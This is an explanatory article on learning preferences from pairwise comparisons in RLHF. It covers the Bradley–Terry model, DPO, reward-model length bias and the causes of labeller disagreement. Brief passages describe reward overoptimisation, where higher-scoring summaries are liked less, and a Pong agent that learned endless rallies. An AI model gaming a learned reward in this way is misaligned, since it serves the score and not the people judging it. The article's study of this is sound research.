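# Learning preferences from pairwise comparisons and adapting language models to new labellers

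## How comparing two answers trains a language model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Most of these judgements are comparisons, in which a person reads a prompt and two answers and picks the better one. Developers use many thousands of these picks to build a model that scores answers, and then train the language model to write answers that score well.

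A language model first learns to predict the next word in a vast body of text. The training that follows is called post-training, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides into three kinds. Instruction fine-tuning teaches the model to respond in a question-and-answer format. Preference fine-tuning, which includes RLHF, shapes tone, length and other qualities that people recognise more easily than they can define. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains the model on problems whose answers a program can check. RLHF drew most of the attention in early 2023, just after the release of ChatGPT, and is now one part of a longer process. It is still useful for judgements that a program cannot check, such as whether a brief reply is better than a thorough one.

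### One prompt, from start to finish

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether it is safe to take ibuprofen and paracetamol together. A one-line answer might say that most adults can, at the usual dose of each. A longer answer might say the same and add three paragraphs about daily limits, people who should avoid ibuprofen, cold remedies that already contain paracetamol, and signs that call for a doctor. Both answers are correct, but they differ in what they leave out and how long they take to read.

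Both answers can come from the same model. A language model chooses each word at random, using the probabilities it assigns to possible next words, so running it twice on one prompt usually gives two different texts. Researchers call the model that writes the answers the policy. They can also use answers from other sources. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarise posts from the discussion site Reddit, and compared the current policy's summaries with summaries by its earlier version and by the people who wrote the posts.

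The pair then goes to a labeller, a person who judges which of two answers to a prompt is better. Many papers call this person an annotator, rater or user. Each judgement by one labeller is a comparison. The format varies between studies. Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) saw the two answers side by side and chose on a five-point scale, from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better". Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, asked labellers to rank between four and nine answers at once. This yields comparisons faster, because a ranking of four answers contains six pairs and a ranking of nine contains thirty-six. Suppose two labellers, Ruth and Omar, compare the answers to the painkiller question, and Ruth picks the short answer while Omar picks the long one.

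Developers can't pay Ruth and Omar to read every answer a policy writes during training, so they use the comparisons to train a substitute called the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the score. Developers usually start with a copy of the language model and replace its final layer, which produces words, with one that produces a number. They then adjust the model on the comparisons until the answers labellers picked tend to score higher than the ones they rejected. A formula called the Bradley–Terry model relates the gap between two scores to the chance that a labeller prefers one answer to the other. Because only the gap matters, adding five points to every score would change no prediction, and a score of 2.3 is meaningful only relative to the scores of other answers to the same prompt.

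The reward model is useful because it can score answers that no person has read, but it can also pick up biases that its labellers do not share. Stiennon and colleagues had people make small edits to improve summaries, then checked whether the reward model preferred the improved versions. When the edits made the summary shorter, their larger reward model preferred the improved version only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for human judges. A reward model with that bias would lean towards Omar's answer largely because of its length.

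In the last step, the policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. Ouyang and colleagues did this on about 31,000 prompts. If the long painkiller answer scores higher, the policy becomes more likely to give long answers to this question and probably to similar ones.

During training, developers also subtract a penalty from the score, which grows as the policy's probabilities move away from those of the model it started as. Stiennon and colleagues explain that the penalty discourages the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer and keeps its text similar to the text the reward model was trained on, where the scores are most reliable. They also varied the strength of the penalty to see how further optimisation affected the summaries. With light optimisation, labellers liked the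 summaries better than before. With more, labellers liked them less than the reward model predicted, and at the extreme, summaries with higher scores tended to be the ones people liked less.

Developers can also repeat the process, collecting new comparisons on the new policy's answers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed why this can be necessary. When all the comparisons came from the start of training, a program playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless rallies.

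Training on comparisons can produce large gains. In the summarisation work, people preferred the summaries of a model with 1.3 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) to the human-written reference summaries 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger, trained only to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%. Some of that advantage comes from length, since the models trained on comparisons also wrote longer summaries. At a larger model size, length accounted for about a third of the gap. For general instructions, Ouyang and colleagues report that labellers preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter model, trained on demonstrations and then on comparisons, to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

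Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) starts from the fact that, given the penalty for drifting, every way of scoring answers has a corresponding best policy. An answer's score can therefore be calculated from the policy itself, using how much more likely it makes the answer than the starting model did. Training on Omar's comparison makes the long answer more likely relative to the short one, with bigger adjustments when the policy has the pair in the wrong order. In tests on models of up to six billion parameters, DPO matched or beat the usual reinforcement learning at controlling sentiment, summarising, and answering single questions. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the method as simpler to implement and steadier to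 train. DPO relies on the same comparisons and ordinarily on the same Bradley–Terry assumption, so it does not settle whether the model should follow Ruth's preference or Omar's.

### Why people compare answers instead of grading them

Ruth compares two answers instead of giving each a mark out of five because people use marks differently. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgements, one annotator's average mark was 2.30 and another's was 3.65. One gave the extreme marks, 1 or 5, to 10% of items; another gave them to 81%. A harsh marker and a generous one can still agree about which of two things is better, and a comparison records that agreement without their marking habits. In the same study, the correlation between each annotator's ranking and the group's ranged from 0.78 to 0.92 when annotators compared pairs, modestly higher than the range of 0.71 to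 0.87 when they gave marks.

Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons because they found it much easier for people to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores. They also tested whether comparisons train the reward model better even without human error, by training it on computed scores instead. On simulated robots, comparisons worked much better, probably because the scores varied so widely in size. On Atari games, neither was consistently better.

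Comparing answers is also easier for people than showing the model what to do. A labeller who can't write a good answer about drug interactions may still know which of two answers they would rather receive. The same is true of physical skills. Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time.

Comparing answers does not reliably save time. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) timed eight people and found no significant speed advantage over direct ratings, since each comparison meant reading two captions instead of one, although the raters agreed more when comparing. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) reports that comparisons amplify trivial differences in tone and style and can be circular, with A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A. That study tested AI systems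 as judges, so it is only weak evidence about human labellers.

A bare choice also leaves out how strongly the labeller prefers one answer, which the five-point scale partly restores. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* asked ten participants to repeat their judgements after three days without seeing their earlier choices. Across 75 comparisons, they preferred the same answer both times in 68.0% of cases. The figure was 73.9% when they had first called one answer much better, and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. The sample is small, but it suggests that a single comparison is a noisy measurement of the labeller's own preference, especially when that preference is weak.

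### Origins

Learning from comparisons is much older than language models. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone showed in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* how to place handwriting samples, weights or opinions on a numerical scale using only judgements of which of two was greater or better. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their formula in 1952, and Bradley's later review, *Paired Comparisons*, lists food technology, marketing research and sport as the main areas of use for such methods. Christiano and colleagues combined the idea with modern reinforcement learning in 2017. Stiennon and colleagues applied it to summaries written by large language models in 2020, and Ouyang and colleagues extended it to instructions of all kinds in 2022 with OpenAI's InstructGPT models.

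Thurstone's law applied primarily to one person judging the same pair many times. He thought it could usually be extended to a group in which each person judges once, provided that prejudices for or against particular features did not split the group. If Ruth and Omar's tastes in length are settled, they are a small example of such a split.

### Pooling labellers, and meeting new ones

The standard method, pooled training, does not account for such a split. It fits one reward model or policy to all labellers' comparisons without recording who made them. Ruth's judgement becomes a row of data with the prompt, the two answers, and a mark against the short one. Omar's row is identical except that the mark is against the long one. The data therefore cannot show whether the rows came from two people with different tastes or one person who cannot decide.

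Disagreement between labellers limits a model's pairwise accuracy, which is the share of held-out comparisons (ones kept back from training) in which the model scores the preferred answer higher. Guessing gives 50%. On the painkiller question, a model with one score per answer must get either Ruth or Omar wrong, so it cannot do better than 50% on their two comparisons. The limit is higher across a whole dataset because labellers often agree. The labellers who produced the training data for Ouyang and colleagues agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. An accuracy in the low seventies may therefore be close to the best that a single set of scores can do.

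Accuracy also depends on whether the held-out comparisons come from seen labellers, whose other comparisons were in the original training data, or unseen labellers, who contributed none. Ouyang and colleagues divided their labellers into five groups, trained reward models on comparisons from four groups and tested them on the fifth. Pairwise accuracy was 72.4% for seen labellers and 69.6% for unseen ones.

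A drop of under three points is encouraging but easy to overinterpret. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through a screening test and gave them detailed instructions and a shared chat room for questions. People selected and coached in the same way ought to resemble one another. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their models are aligned to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers, and they call for more work on broader groups of users and on cases where people disagree.

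Suppose a third person, Lena, starts using the chatbot. She is an unseen labeller, and she is willing to judge four pairs of answers. These comparisons are her support set, the few comparisons from a new labeller or group that developers use to adapt the model. If Lena picks the short answer all four times, she may like brevity in general, she may like it only for simple medical questions, or the long answers may have been badly written. Her four choices may fit all three explanations equally well, but the model would need to answer her fifth question differently under each one.

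Training a model this way raises three questions. The first is what a reward model's score measures once the model has been fitted to thousands of picks. The second is what happens to disagreement when Ruth's and Omar's picks go into the same data. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, argue that research has dealt almost exclusively with extending known preferences to new answers, and has neglected how to combine the preferences of people who differ. They add that each labeller sees only a small part of what a model might write, and that labellers may not represent the wider public. The third question, which is Lena's, is how a model trained on some people's picks can serve others with no more judgements than a newcomer would be willing to give.

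## The Bradley–Terry model: from choices to scores

The Bradley–Terry model links labellers' picks to the reward model's scores through an exact formula. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two answers to the same prompt. The model assumes that

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ turns the gap between A's score and B's into the probability that A wins. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of one point gives 73%, two points 88% and three points 95%. The gap also gives the odds, which are the chance that A wins divided by the chance that B wins. Each extra point multiplies the odds by e, about 2.72, so the gap is the natural logarithm of the odds. If three labellers in four prefer A, the odds are three to one and the matching gap is log 3, or about 1.10.

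### One training step

Developers look for the scores that make the labellers' actual picks as probable as possible. For each comparison they compute a loss,

loss = −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)),

which is close to zero when the reward model gave the labeller's pick a high probability, and grows as that probability falls. They then adjust the reward model to reduce the average loss.

Suppose the reward model currently scores the long painkiller answer 1.2 and the short one 0.4. The gap of 0.8 gives a predicted 69% chance that a labeller prefers the long answer. Omar picks the long answer, so the loss for his choice is −log 0.69 = 0.37. Ruth picks the short one, so the loss for hers is −log 0.31 = 1.17.

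Training moves each score in the direction opposite to the gradient of the loss. If p is the probability that the model gave to the labeller's pick, the derivative of the loss is −(1 − p) for the winner's score and +(1 − p) for the loser's. A training step therefore raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's by the same amount, which is larger when p is smaller. For Ruth's pick, 1 − p is 0.69. With a step size of 0.5, the short answer's score rises by 0.345 to 0.745, and the long answer's falls by the same amount to 0.855. The predicted probability that a labeller prefers the long answer drops from 69% to 53%. Omar's pick, from the same starting scores, would have moved each score by only 0.155 and raised that probability to 75%.

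A real reward model computes every answer's score from the same parameters, so the training step that lowers this long answer's score also shifts the scores of other long answers. This is how a model trained on a few thousand comparisons can score text that no one has judged.

When many labellers judge the same pair and a share ω of them prefer the long answer, the average gradient of the loss with respect to the gap is σ(gap) − ω. Training therefore settles where the predicted chance equals ω, and an even split gives a gap of zero. If everyone picks the same answer, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, so no finite gap minimises it. The same is true of any pair that only one person has judged. Only the shared parameters, an added penalty or stopping training early can keep the gap from growing without limit.

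### Where the formula comes from

The logistic function can look like an arbitrary choice, but it follows from a simple story about noisy judgement. Suppose a labeller's impression of each answer is a fixed utility plus a random error, which varies with mood, attention and whatever else happens to matter at that moment. The labeller picks the answer that makes the better impression. So A wins whenever

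r(A) + error(A) > r(B) + error(B),

or in other words whenever error(B) − error(A) is smaller than r(A) − r(B). The chance of that depends only on the gap and on how the difference between the two errors varies. If the errors are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the high side, their difference follows the logistic distribution exactly, and the result is the Bradley–Terry formula.

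Thurstone's earlier model has the same structure but assumes normally distributed errors. In its simplest version, where the errors are independent and have equal variance, the cumulative normal distribution replaces σ. The two models are hard to tell apart in the middle of the range. The table below uses a normal curve stretched by a factor of 1.7, which makes the two nearly coincide there.

| Gap in score | Bradley–Terry | Normal errors |
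|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 72.2% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 88.0% |
| 4 | 98.2% | 99.1% |
| 6 | 99.75% | 99.98% |

The two models differ in how likely they make upsets. At a gap of six points, the weaker answer wins about once in 400 comparisons under Bradley–Terry and about once in 4,800 under the normal version. This affects training when a labeller misreads a question or clicks the wrong button. Under Bradley–Terry, the pull of a single comparison on either score never exceeds 1, however large the upset. Under the normal version, the pull keeps growing with the size of the upset and is already about 2.2 at six points. Careless labels therefore distort the scores less under Bradley–Terry, which is a practical advantage but not evidence about which errors people really make.

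### The same formula inside the policy

DPO, which needs no separate reward model, puts the policy's own probabilities into this formula. As Rafailov and colleagues show, the best policy under the penalty for drifting gives each answer y to a prompt the probability

π(y) = π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z,

where π₀ is the starting model, β is the strength of the penalty, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the score gives

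r(y) = β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z.

Z is a sum over every answer the model could write, which is far too expensive to compute. But it is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. What remains goes into the Bradley–Terry loss:

loss = −log σ(β log[π(winner)/π₀(winner)] − β log[π(loser)/π₀(loser)]).

When β = 0.1, expressing a three-to-one preference requires the policy to raise the winner's probability relative to the loser's by a factor of 3¹⁰, or 59,049, compared with the starting model. Because the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its words, even a factor this large requires an average increase of less than 6% per word in a 200-word answer.

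The DPO gradient contains the same surprise factor, 1 − p. Rafailov and colleagues found that without it, a language model trained to favour winners over losers can degenerate.

### What the comparisons leave open

A constant added to both scores cancels, as Z does, and the constant can differ between prompts. Rafailov and colleagues prove that such shifts also leave the best policy unchanged, so they are harmless in ordinary RLHF. But they matter when someone compares scores across prompts.

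*PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for training personalised reward models, gives an example with two prompts. On one, the preferred and rejected answers score 101 and 100. On the other, they score 1 and 0. The model ranks both pairs correctly, so its pairwise accuracy is 100%. But the preferred answer that scores 1 ranks below the rejected answer that scores 100, so the preferred answer scores higher in only three of the four possible combinations of a preferred and a rejected answer. Subtracting each pair's average turns both pairs into 0.5 and −0.5. Xu and colleagues train their model towards centred scores of this kind so that it can judge answers one at a time.

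Blocking every answer that scores below 10, or averaging scores by topic to find where a chatbot is weakest, therefore relies on a part of the score that the comparisons do not determine. The usual test on held-out pairs does not detect this problem. In a model with separate scores for each labeller, the shift can also differ between labellers, so Ruth and Omar may not like an answer equally even if it scores 2.3 for both.

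The unit of the score is also a convention. If the errors in a labeller's judgement have scale s, the chance of preferring A is σ((u(A) − u(B))/s), where u is the labeller's underlying utility. The comparisons determine only the ratio of the utility gap to s. Suppose Ruth cares a lot about brevity but reads in a hurry, so her utility gap is 4 and her error scale is 4. Omar mildly prefers detail and reads carefully, so his gap is 1 and his error scale is 0.5. Ruth picks the short answer 73% of the time, and Omar picks the long one 88% of the time. Separate Bradley–Terry fits give Ruth a gap of 1 and Omar a gap of 2, so Omar appears to care twice as much as Ruth, although in this example she cares four times as much as he does. Asking each of them the same question a hundred more times would not correct this, because it would only make the estimates of these percentages more precise.

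Standard training sets s to 1 for everyone, and doubling every score changes the best policy in the same way as halving the penalty β. Labellers who choose consistently will therefore move a policy further from its starting point than labellers with the same tastes who choose erratically.

### Cases that break the model

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that answers can be ranked and that the gaps between their scores add up. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, then A must beat C 88% of the time. Real choices can break this rule in several ways.

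Cycles are the clearest example of preferences that scores cannot represent. Suppose Ruth prefers the shorter of two answers unless the longer one contains much more safety information. She compares a one-line answer (A), a one-paragraph answer (B) and a three-paragraph answer (C). She prefers A to B and B to C, but she prefers C to A because A leaves out too many warnings. Each choice is sensible, but no set of scores can reproduce all three, since r(A) > r(B) and r(B) > r(C) imply r(A) > r(C), as *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) notes. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) traces human cycles to this kind of switching, where different qualities decide different comparisons. If Ruth followed each of these preferences 70% of the time and the developers asked about each pair equally often, the best Bradley–Terry fit would give all three answers the same score and predict 50% for every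 pair.

Language models' own choices also contain cycles, which matters where developers use AI judges in place of people. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tested a looser condition than Bradley–Terry. If A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, then A should beat C at a rate at least as high as either of those. Every combination of model and dataset tested broke this rule by more than chance would explain. On moral dilemmas about whom to sacrifice, one open model chose a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete. There is less evidence on how often people's choices form similar cycles when they compare chatbot answers.

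How a labeller judges an answer can also depend on the answer shown beside it, even when the preferences contain no cycle. Let A be the short painkiller answer, B the long one, and C an answer that gives a dangerous dose. A labeller spots the error in C and rejects it 95% of the time, whether it is paired with A or B. To match both rates, Bradley–Terry must give A and B equal scores. But when A and B are compared, neither contains an error, so the labeller notices their length and chooses A 80% of the time. If each pair is compared equally often, the best fit predicts 77% for A over B, 98% for A over C and 92% for B over C. All three predictions are tolerably close but wrong, and more data will not correct them.

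Bradley–Terry can also fail when labellers have different scores. Suppose half of them put the long answer three points above the short one, and the other half put it one point below. The model fits each half perfectly. Together, 61% prefer the long answer, which corresponds to a gap of 0.45, although the average of the two gaps is 1. With only two answers, the model can still fit the pooled choices, because some gap always matches the observed share. With three answers, one set of scores may not fit. If Ruth ranks them A, B, C, Omar ranks them B, C, A, and Lena ranks them C, A, B, then two out of three prefer A to B, two out of three prefer B to C, and two out of three prefer C to A. The pooled preferences are circular even though each person's ranking is consistent. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a proof that the mix of labellers cannot be identified from choices between two answers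 alone, and that this takes rankings of three or more.

### What the fit recovers when the model is wrong

The usual training produces scores whether or not these assumptions hold. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) worked out what those scores mean.

Bradley–Terry can match how often each answer beats every other answer if the odds of A over B always equal h(A)/h(B), where h is a positive number attached to each answer. Drawing the winning answer from one source and the losing answer from another, independently of each other, guarantees this. An answer's score is then the logarithm of the ratio of how often it appears as a winner to how often it appears as a loser. Conversely, any preferences that fit Bradley–Terry could have come from such a process. If developers made each winning answer by editing the losing one,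 the two are far from independent, and Bradley–Terry may describe the data poorly.

Pukdee and colleagues' main result concerns the case where no scores fit the preferences exactly. They prove that the Bradley–Terry loss equals a constant plus a weighted average of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and predicted shares for each pair. This divergence is zero when the two shares agree and grows as they differ more. Each pair is weighted by how often it appears in the data. Training therefore finds the closest Bradley–Terry approximation to the labellers' preferences, where "closest" depends on which pairs the developers chose to ask about.

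If Bradley–Terry is correct, the weights don't matter in the end, because the right scores bring the mismatch to zero on every pair in the data. If it is wrong, the weights can change the ranking. In the earlier cycle, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time. If the developers ask about A and B eight times as often as about either of the other pairs, the fit ranks A first, C second and B last. It also predicts that A beats C 58% of the time, when the true figure is 30%. If they ask most often about B and C instead, B moves from last place to first, even though the labellers and their preferences are the same.

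When the scores can be adjusted independently, the best fit makes each answer's predicted win rate, averaged over the opponents it met, equal to its actual average win rate. Predictions for particular pairs can still be wrong, but each answer's errors cancel out. This is why the model is linked to the Borda count, a voting rule based on average wins.

Pukdee and colleagues used this to design a test on simulated data. They took preferences that fit Bradley–Terry exactly and added small cycles that left every average win rate, and therefore the best scores, unchanged. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072, the fitted scores approached the best scores both with and without the cycles. The average error in the predicted probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points without the cycles, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 points with them. A reward model can therefore look well trained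 because its scores have stabilised, while its predictions for particular pairs are still wrong.

Even when the model is right, the choice of pairs affects how much data the fit needs. Pukdee and colleagues show that learning is easier when the gaps between scores are large and when the training comparisons cover the differences that will matter later, a property they call connectivity. They trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested them on UltraFeedback, a collection of answers to general instructions. Another reward model supplied the correct labels for the test. Two datasets centred on safety gave accuracies of 74% and 75% despite large gaps. A third, SHP, had smaller gaps but far better coverage and gave 78%. UltraFeedback's own training data, which had the largest gaps and good coverage, gave 82%.

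### Predicting the choice from both answers

A general preference model takes two answers and predicts the choice between them, instead of giving each answer its own score. The direct way to build one is to train a language model to output the winner from the prompt and both answers. Such a model can learn that a labeller attends to length in one pairing and to errors in another, and it can represent cycles.

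Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, point out two drawbacks of having a language model read two answers together and predict which is preferred. First, ranking ten answers takes 45 pairwise predictions, compared with ten if each answer is scored separately. Second, language models read text in order, so swapping the two answers can change the prediction. Shuffling their order during training reduces this effect but doesn't remove it.

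Their own design keeps the cost down by giving each answer a short list of numbers instead of a single score. In the simplest version, answer A gets two numbers, (a₁, a₂), and answer B gets (b₁, b₂). The model replaces the gap in the Bradley–Terry formula with

s(A, B) = a₁b₂ − a₂b₁.

Swapping A and B reverses the sign, so the order of presentation cannot affect the result. If the second number is always 1, the expression becomes a₁ − b₁, which is the Bradley–Terry model. If both numbers can vary, the model can also represent cycles. For example, three answers can be represented as arrows of length 1, spaced evenly around a circle. Each answer then beats the next with s = 0.87, or a probability of 70%, which is the cycle that a single score could not represent. With enough pairs of numbers per answer, the model can reproduce any pattern of pairwise preferences.

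Zhang and colleagues tested it on cycles they built from UltraFeedback, such as one in which honesty beats truthfulness, truthfulness beats helpfulness, and helpfulness beats honesty. Their model predicted every comparison correctly, while Bradley–Terry models scored between 50% and 63%. This shows that the model can represent cycles, but because these were artificial, it is unclear how much the model is needed for real labellers. On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, the gain was 7.4 points with a two-billion-parameter language model (from 74.9% to 82.3%) but only 1.3 points with an eight-billion-parameter one (from 90.6% to 91.9%). Both gains are for the best of four sizes for the list of numbers.

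The results for policies trained on these predictions are less convincing. Zhang and colleagues compared the two kinds of model in four settings, using two model sizes and two training methods, with GPT-4-turbo as the judge. After three rounds of training, policies trained with the general model had win rates 0.7 to 4.1 points higher than those trained with the Bradley–Terry model. They also wrote longer answers, averaging 3,249 tokens against 1,969 in one setting. When the scores were corrected for length, the Bradley–Terry policies did better in all four settings, by 1.4 to 4.5 points.

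Without a single score, developers also can't sort a batch of answers by one number, and if the preferences are circular, there may be no best answer. Reinforcement learning needs a reward for each answer, but preferences now only compare an answer with a particular alternative. Zhang and colleagues compare each answer with others from the current policy and use the average result as its reward, so the reward changes as the policy changes. Other methods treat training as a game between two policies.

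A general preference model doesn't distinguish between labellers either. If it is trained on pooled comparisons, it predicts the share of labellers who would pick the long painkiller answer. If half of them are like Ruth and half are like Omar, the correct prediction is 50%, so a chatbot that relies on it still has no basis for giving Ruth the short answer.

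## Why labellers disagree

Suppose a hundred people compare the two painkiller answers and split evenly. Pooled training uses only the 50% figure, which could have several causes. Some people may have clicked carelessly. The answers may be so close in quality that most people could have picked either one. People may have understood the question differently. Or half of them may like short answers and the other half long ones, as Ruth and Omar do. The cause matters because a larger panel would cancel out careless clicks, but would only measure the split between people like Ruth and people like Omar more precisely.

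### Four causes and how to tell them apart

A slip is a pick the labeller would reverse after reading both answers carefully, with the same understanding of the question. Omar might hit the wrong button, or skim the long answer and miss its warnings. Careless labellers slip on easy pairs too, so researchers can detect them by including pairs in which one answer is clearly worse. Someone who clicks at random 10% of the time will choose the worse answer in about 5% of these pairs. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* discarded 151 of its 972 original judgements because of incomplete answers, failed attention checks or other abnormal behaviour.

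In a near-tie, a labeller's own scores for the two answers differ only slightly compared with the ordinary variation in their impressions, so the Bradley–Terry probability is close to 50%. Ruth might choose one of two long answers today and the other next week if they differ only in the order of their warnings. Asking her again reveals this, provided that she rarely changes her mind on pairs that differ more. Hesitation is another clue. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded how people read answers before choosing, and found that going back and forth between the two answers at least twice was more common among annotators who disagreed, while re-reading was more common among those who agreed.

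Labellers can disagree because they interpret the prompt, or the instruction to pick the "better" answer, differently. They would agree if the meaning were fixed. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who tells a chatbot to pretend to be a database server. In one answer the chatbot introduces itself as a server, and in the other it displays a server's command prompt. The painkiller question is also ambiguous, because it could be about one dose tonight or daily use for a month. To test whether this ambiguity causes disagreement, researchers can add "for one headache" to the prompt and see whether labellers disagree less. Repeating the original question may not reveal the problem, because a person can misread it the same way every time. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes the same ambiguity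 in criteria such as "helpful", which can mean informative to one labeller and emotionally supportive to another.

Some labellers understand the prompt and the task in the same way but prefer different answers because their tastes or values differ. They still disagree when they repeat the comparison, and after clarification. The same labellers should also split the same way on other prompts whose answers differ in the same respect. If Ruth also picks the shorter answers about tax and train times, she probably likes brevity. Otherwise, something else about the short painkiller answer may have appealed to her.

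### How much of a split lasts

Repeated judgements make it possible to calculate how much of a disagreement is stable. Let pᵢ be the chance that labeller i picks the long answer on any one occasion, and let p̄ be the average of these chances. Two different labellers, chosen at random, disagree with probability 2p̄(1 − p̄). One labeller who judges the pair twice disagrees with themselves with probability 2pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which researchers can average over labellers. Subtracting the second rate from the first gives

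disagreement between people − disagreement with oneself = 2 × variance of pᵢ.

The variance is zero when every labeller has the same chance of picking the long answer, and grows as those chances spread apart. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) proves an equivalent identity. Three groups of labellers, each giving half its votes to the long answer, show how the variance behaves.

| Chance of picking the long answer | Different people disagree | Same person disagrees | Difference |
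|---|---|---|---|
| 50% for everyone | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| 80% for half, 20% for the rest | 50% | 32% | 18 points |
| 100% for half, 0% for the rest | 50% | 0% | 50 points |

The formula assumes that a person's two judgements are independent given pᵢ. People who remember their first answer and repeat it will look more consistent than they are. The stable part also includes both people's tastes and their fixed readings of the prompt, so researchers still need to clarify the prompt to separate the two.

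Few preference datasets contain the repeats that this calculation needs. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, examined the judgements of the five most active labellers in the Reddit summary data from Stiennon and colleagues. They measured how often the labellers disagreed with each other, but had to treat each labeller's own consistency as unknown.

In the three-day repeat test from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people were consistent 68% of the time, as one would expect if they picked their usual favourite 80% of the time (the middle row of the table). In some of the other 32% of comparisons, they may have switched to "about the same" instead of reversing their choice. The 32% also can't be subtracted from a disagreement rate in another study. Labellers for Ouyang and colleagues disagreed with one another only 27.4% of the time. Under the formula, people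 in a single study can't disagree with themselves more often than with each other, so the gap between the two studies must come from differences in the people, the tasks or the answers.

People may be more consistent when they judge a property of two answers than when they say which they prefer. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) asked annotators to rate how similar two answers were on a five-point scale, then repeated some pairs in reverse order. Ratings of similarity in meaning were identical in 19 of 24 repeats, and no rating changed by more than one point. But annotators agreed with each other less about meaning (correlation 0.445) than about form (0.688). They may have had stable but different ideas of what counts as the same meaning, although 24 repeats are too few to establish that.

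### What labellers disagree about

Zhang, Wang and colleagues studied disagreement in two datasets that draw mainly on real requests to chatbots. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of answers, and four people compared each pair. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs. Three to five people scored each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 5, and the researchers inferred each person's preferences from these scores. They counted a pair as diverging if people preferred different answers and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged.

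The researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes of disagreement, grouped into four classes. Three of them then labelled 50 new pairs from each dataset. One pair can have several causes, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

| Class | Cause | What divides the labellers | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecification | Which valid reading to answer | 20% | 22% |
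| Response style | Verbosity | How much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
| Response style | Format | Lists, headings or paragraphs | 20% | 32% |
| Response style | Aesthetic taste | Which piece of creative writing is better | 14% | 22% |
| Response style | Complexity | How much knowledge to assume | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | Whether a request is acceptable | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Capabilities | Whether to attempt a doubtful task | 4% | 4% |
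| Refusals | Comply or refuse | Whether to answer or decline | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Refuse or refuse | How to decline | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes | Whether a mistake is there, and how much it matters | 14% | 24% |

Verbosity is the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. In one pair, the two answers to a question about whether gold or silver makes a better gift are 356 and 53 words long. Zhang, Wang and colleagues report that factors such as verbosity, complexity and underspecified prompts influenced more than 75% of disagreements, and they conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences rather than annotators' errors.

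The disagreement rates alone do not show that labellers have different tastes. If labellers with the same tastes each independently picked the worse answer 10% of the time, a panel of four would split on 34% of pairs and a panel of three on 27%. These rates are close to those in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, although the researchers' filter for slight preferences makes the comparison inexact. Labellers had significant preferences for opposite answers in 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs. This is stronger evidence of different tastes, because mistakes and near-ties should produce fewer splits of this kind.

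The causes in the table are also the researchers' interpretations. They labelled only pairs on which people had disagreed, and two answers to the same prompt nearly always differ in length. Without the same labels for pairs on which people agreed, it is hard to know how often length caused the disagreement. The three researchers agreed only moderately about the full set of causes for each pair (a kappa of just under 0.6 in both datasets, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The taxonomy is a good list of possible causes, but clarifying the prompts and asking the same people again would be a better way to test which ones actually divided labellers.

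### Who prefers what

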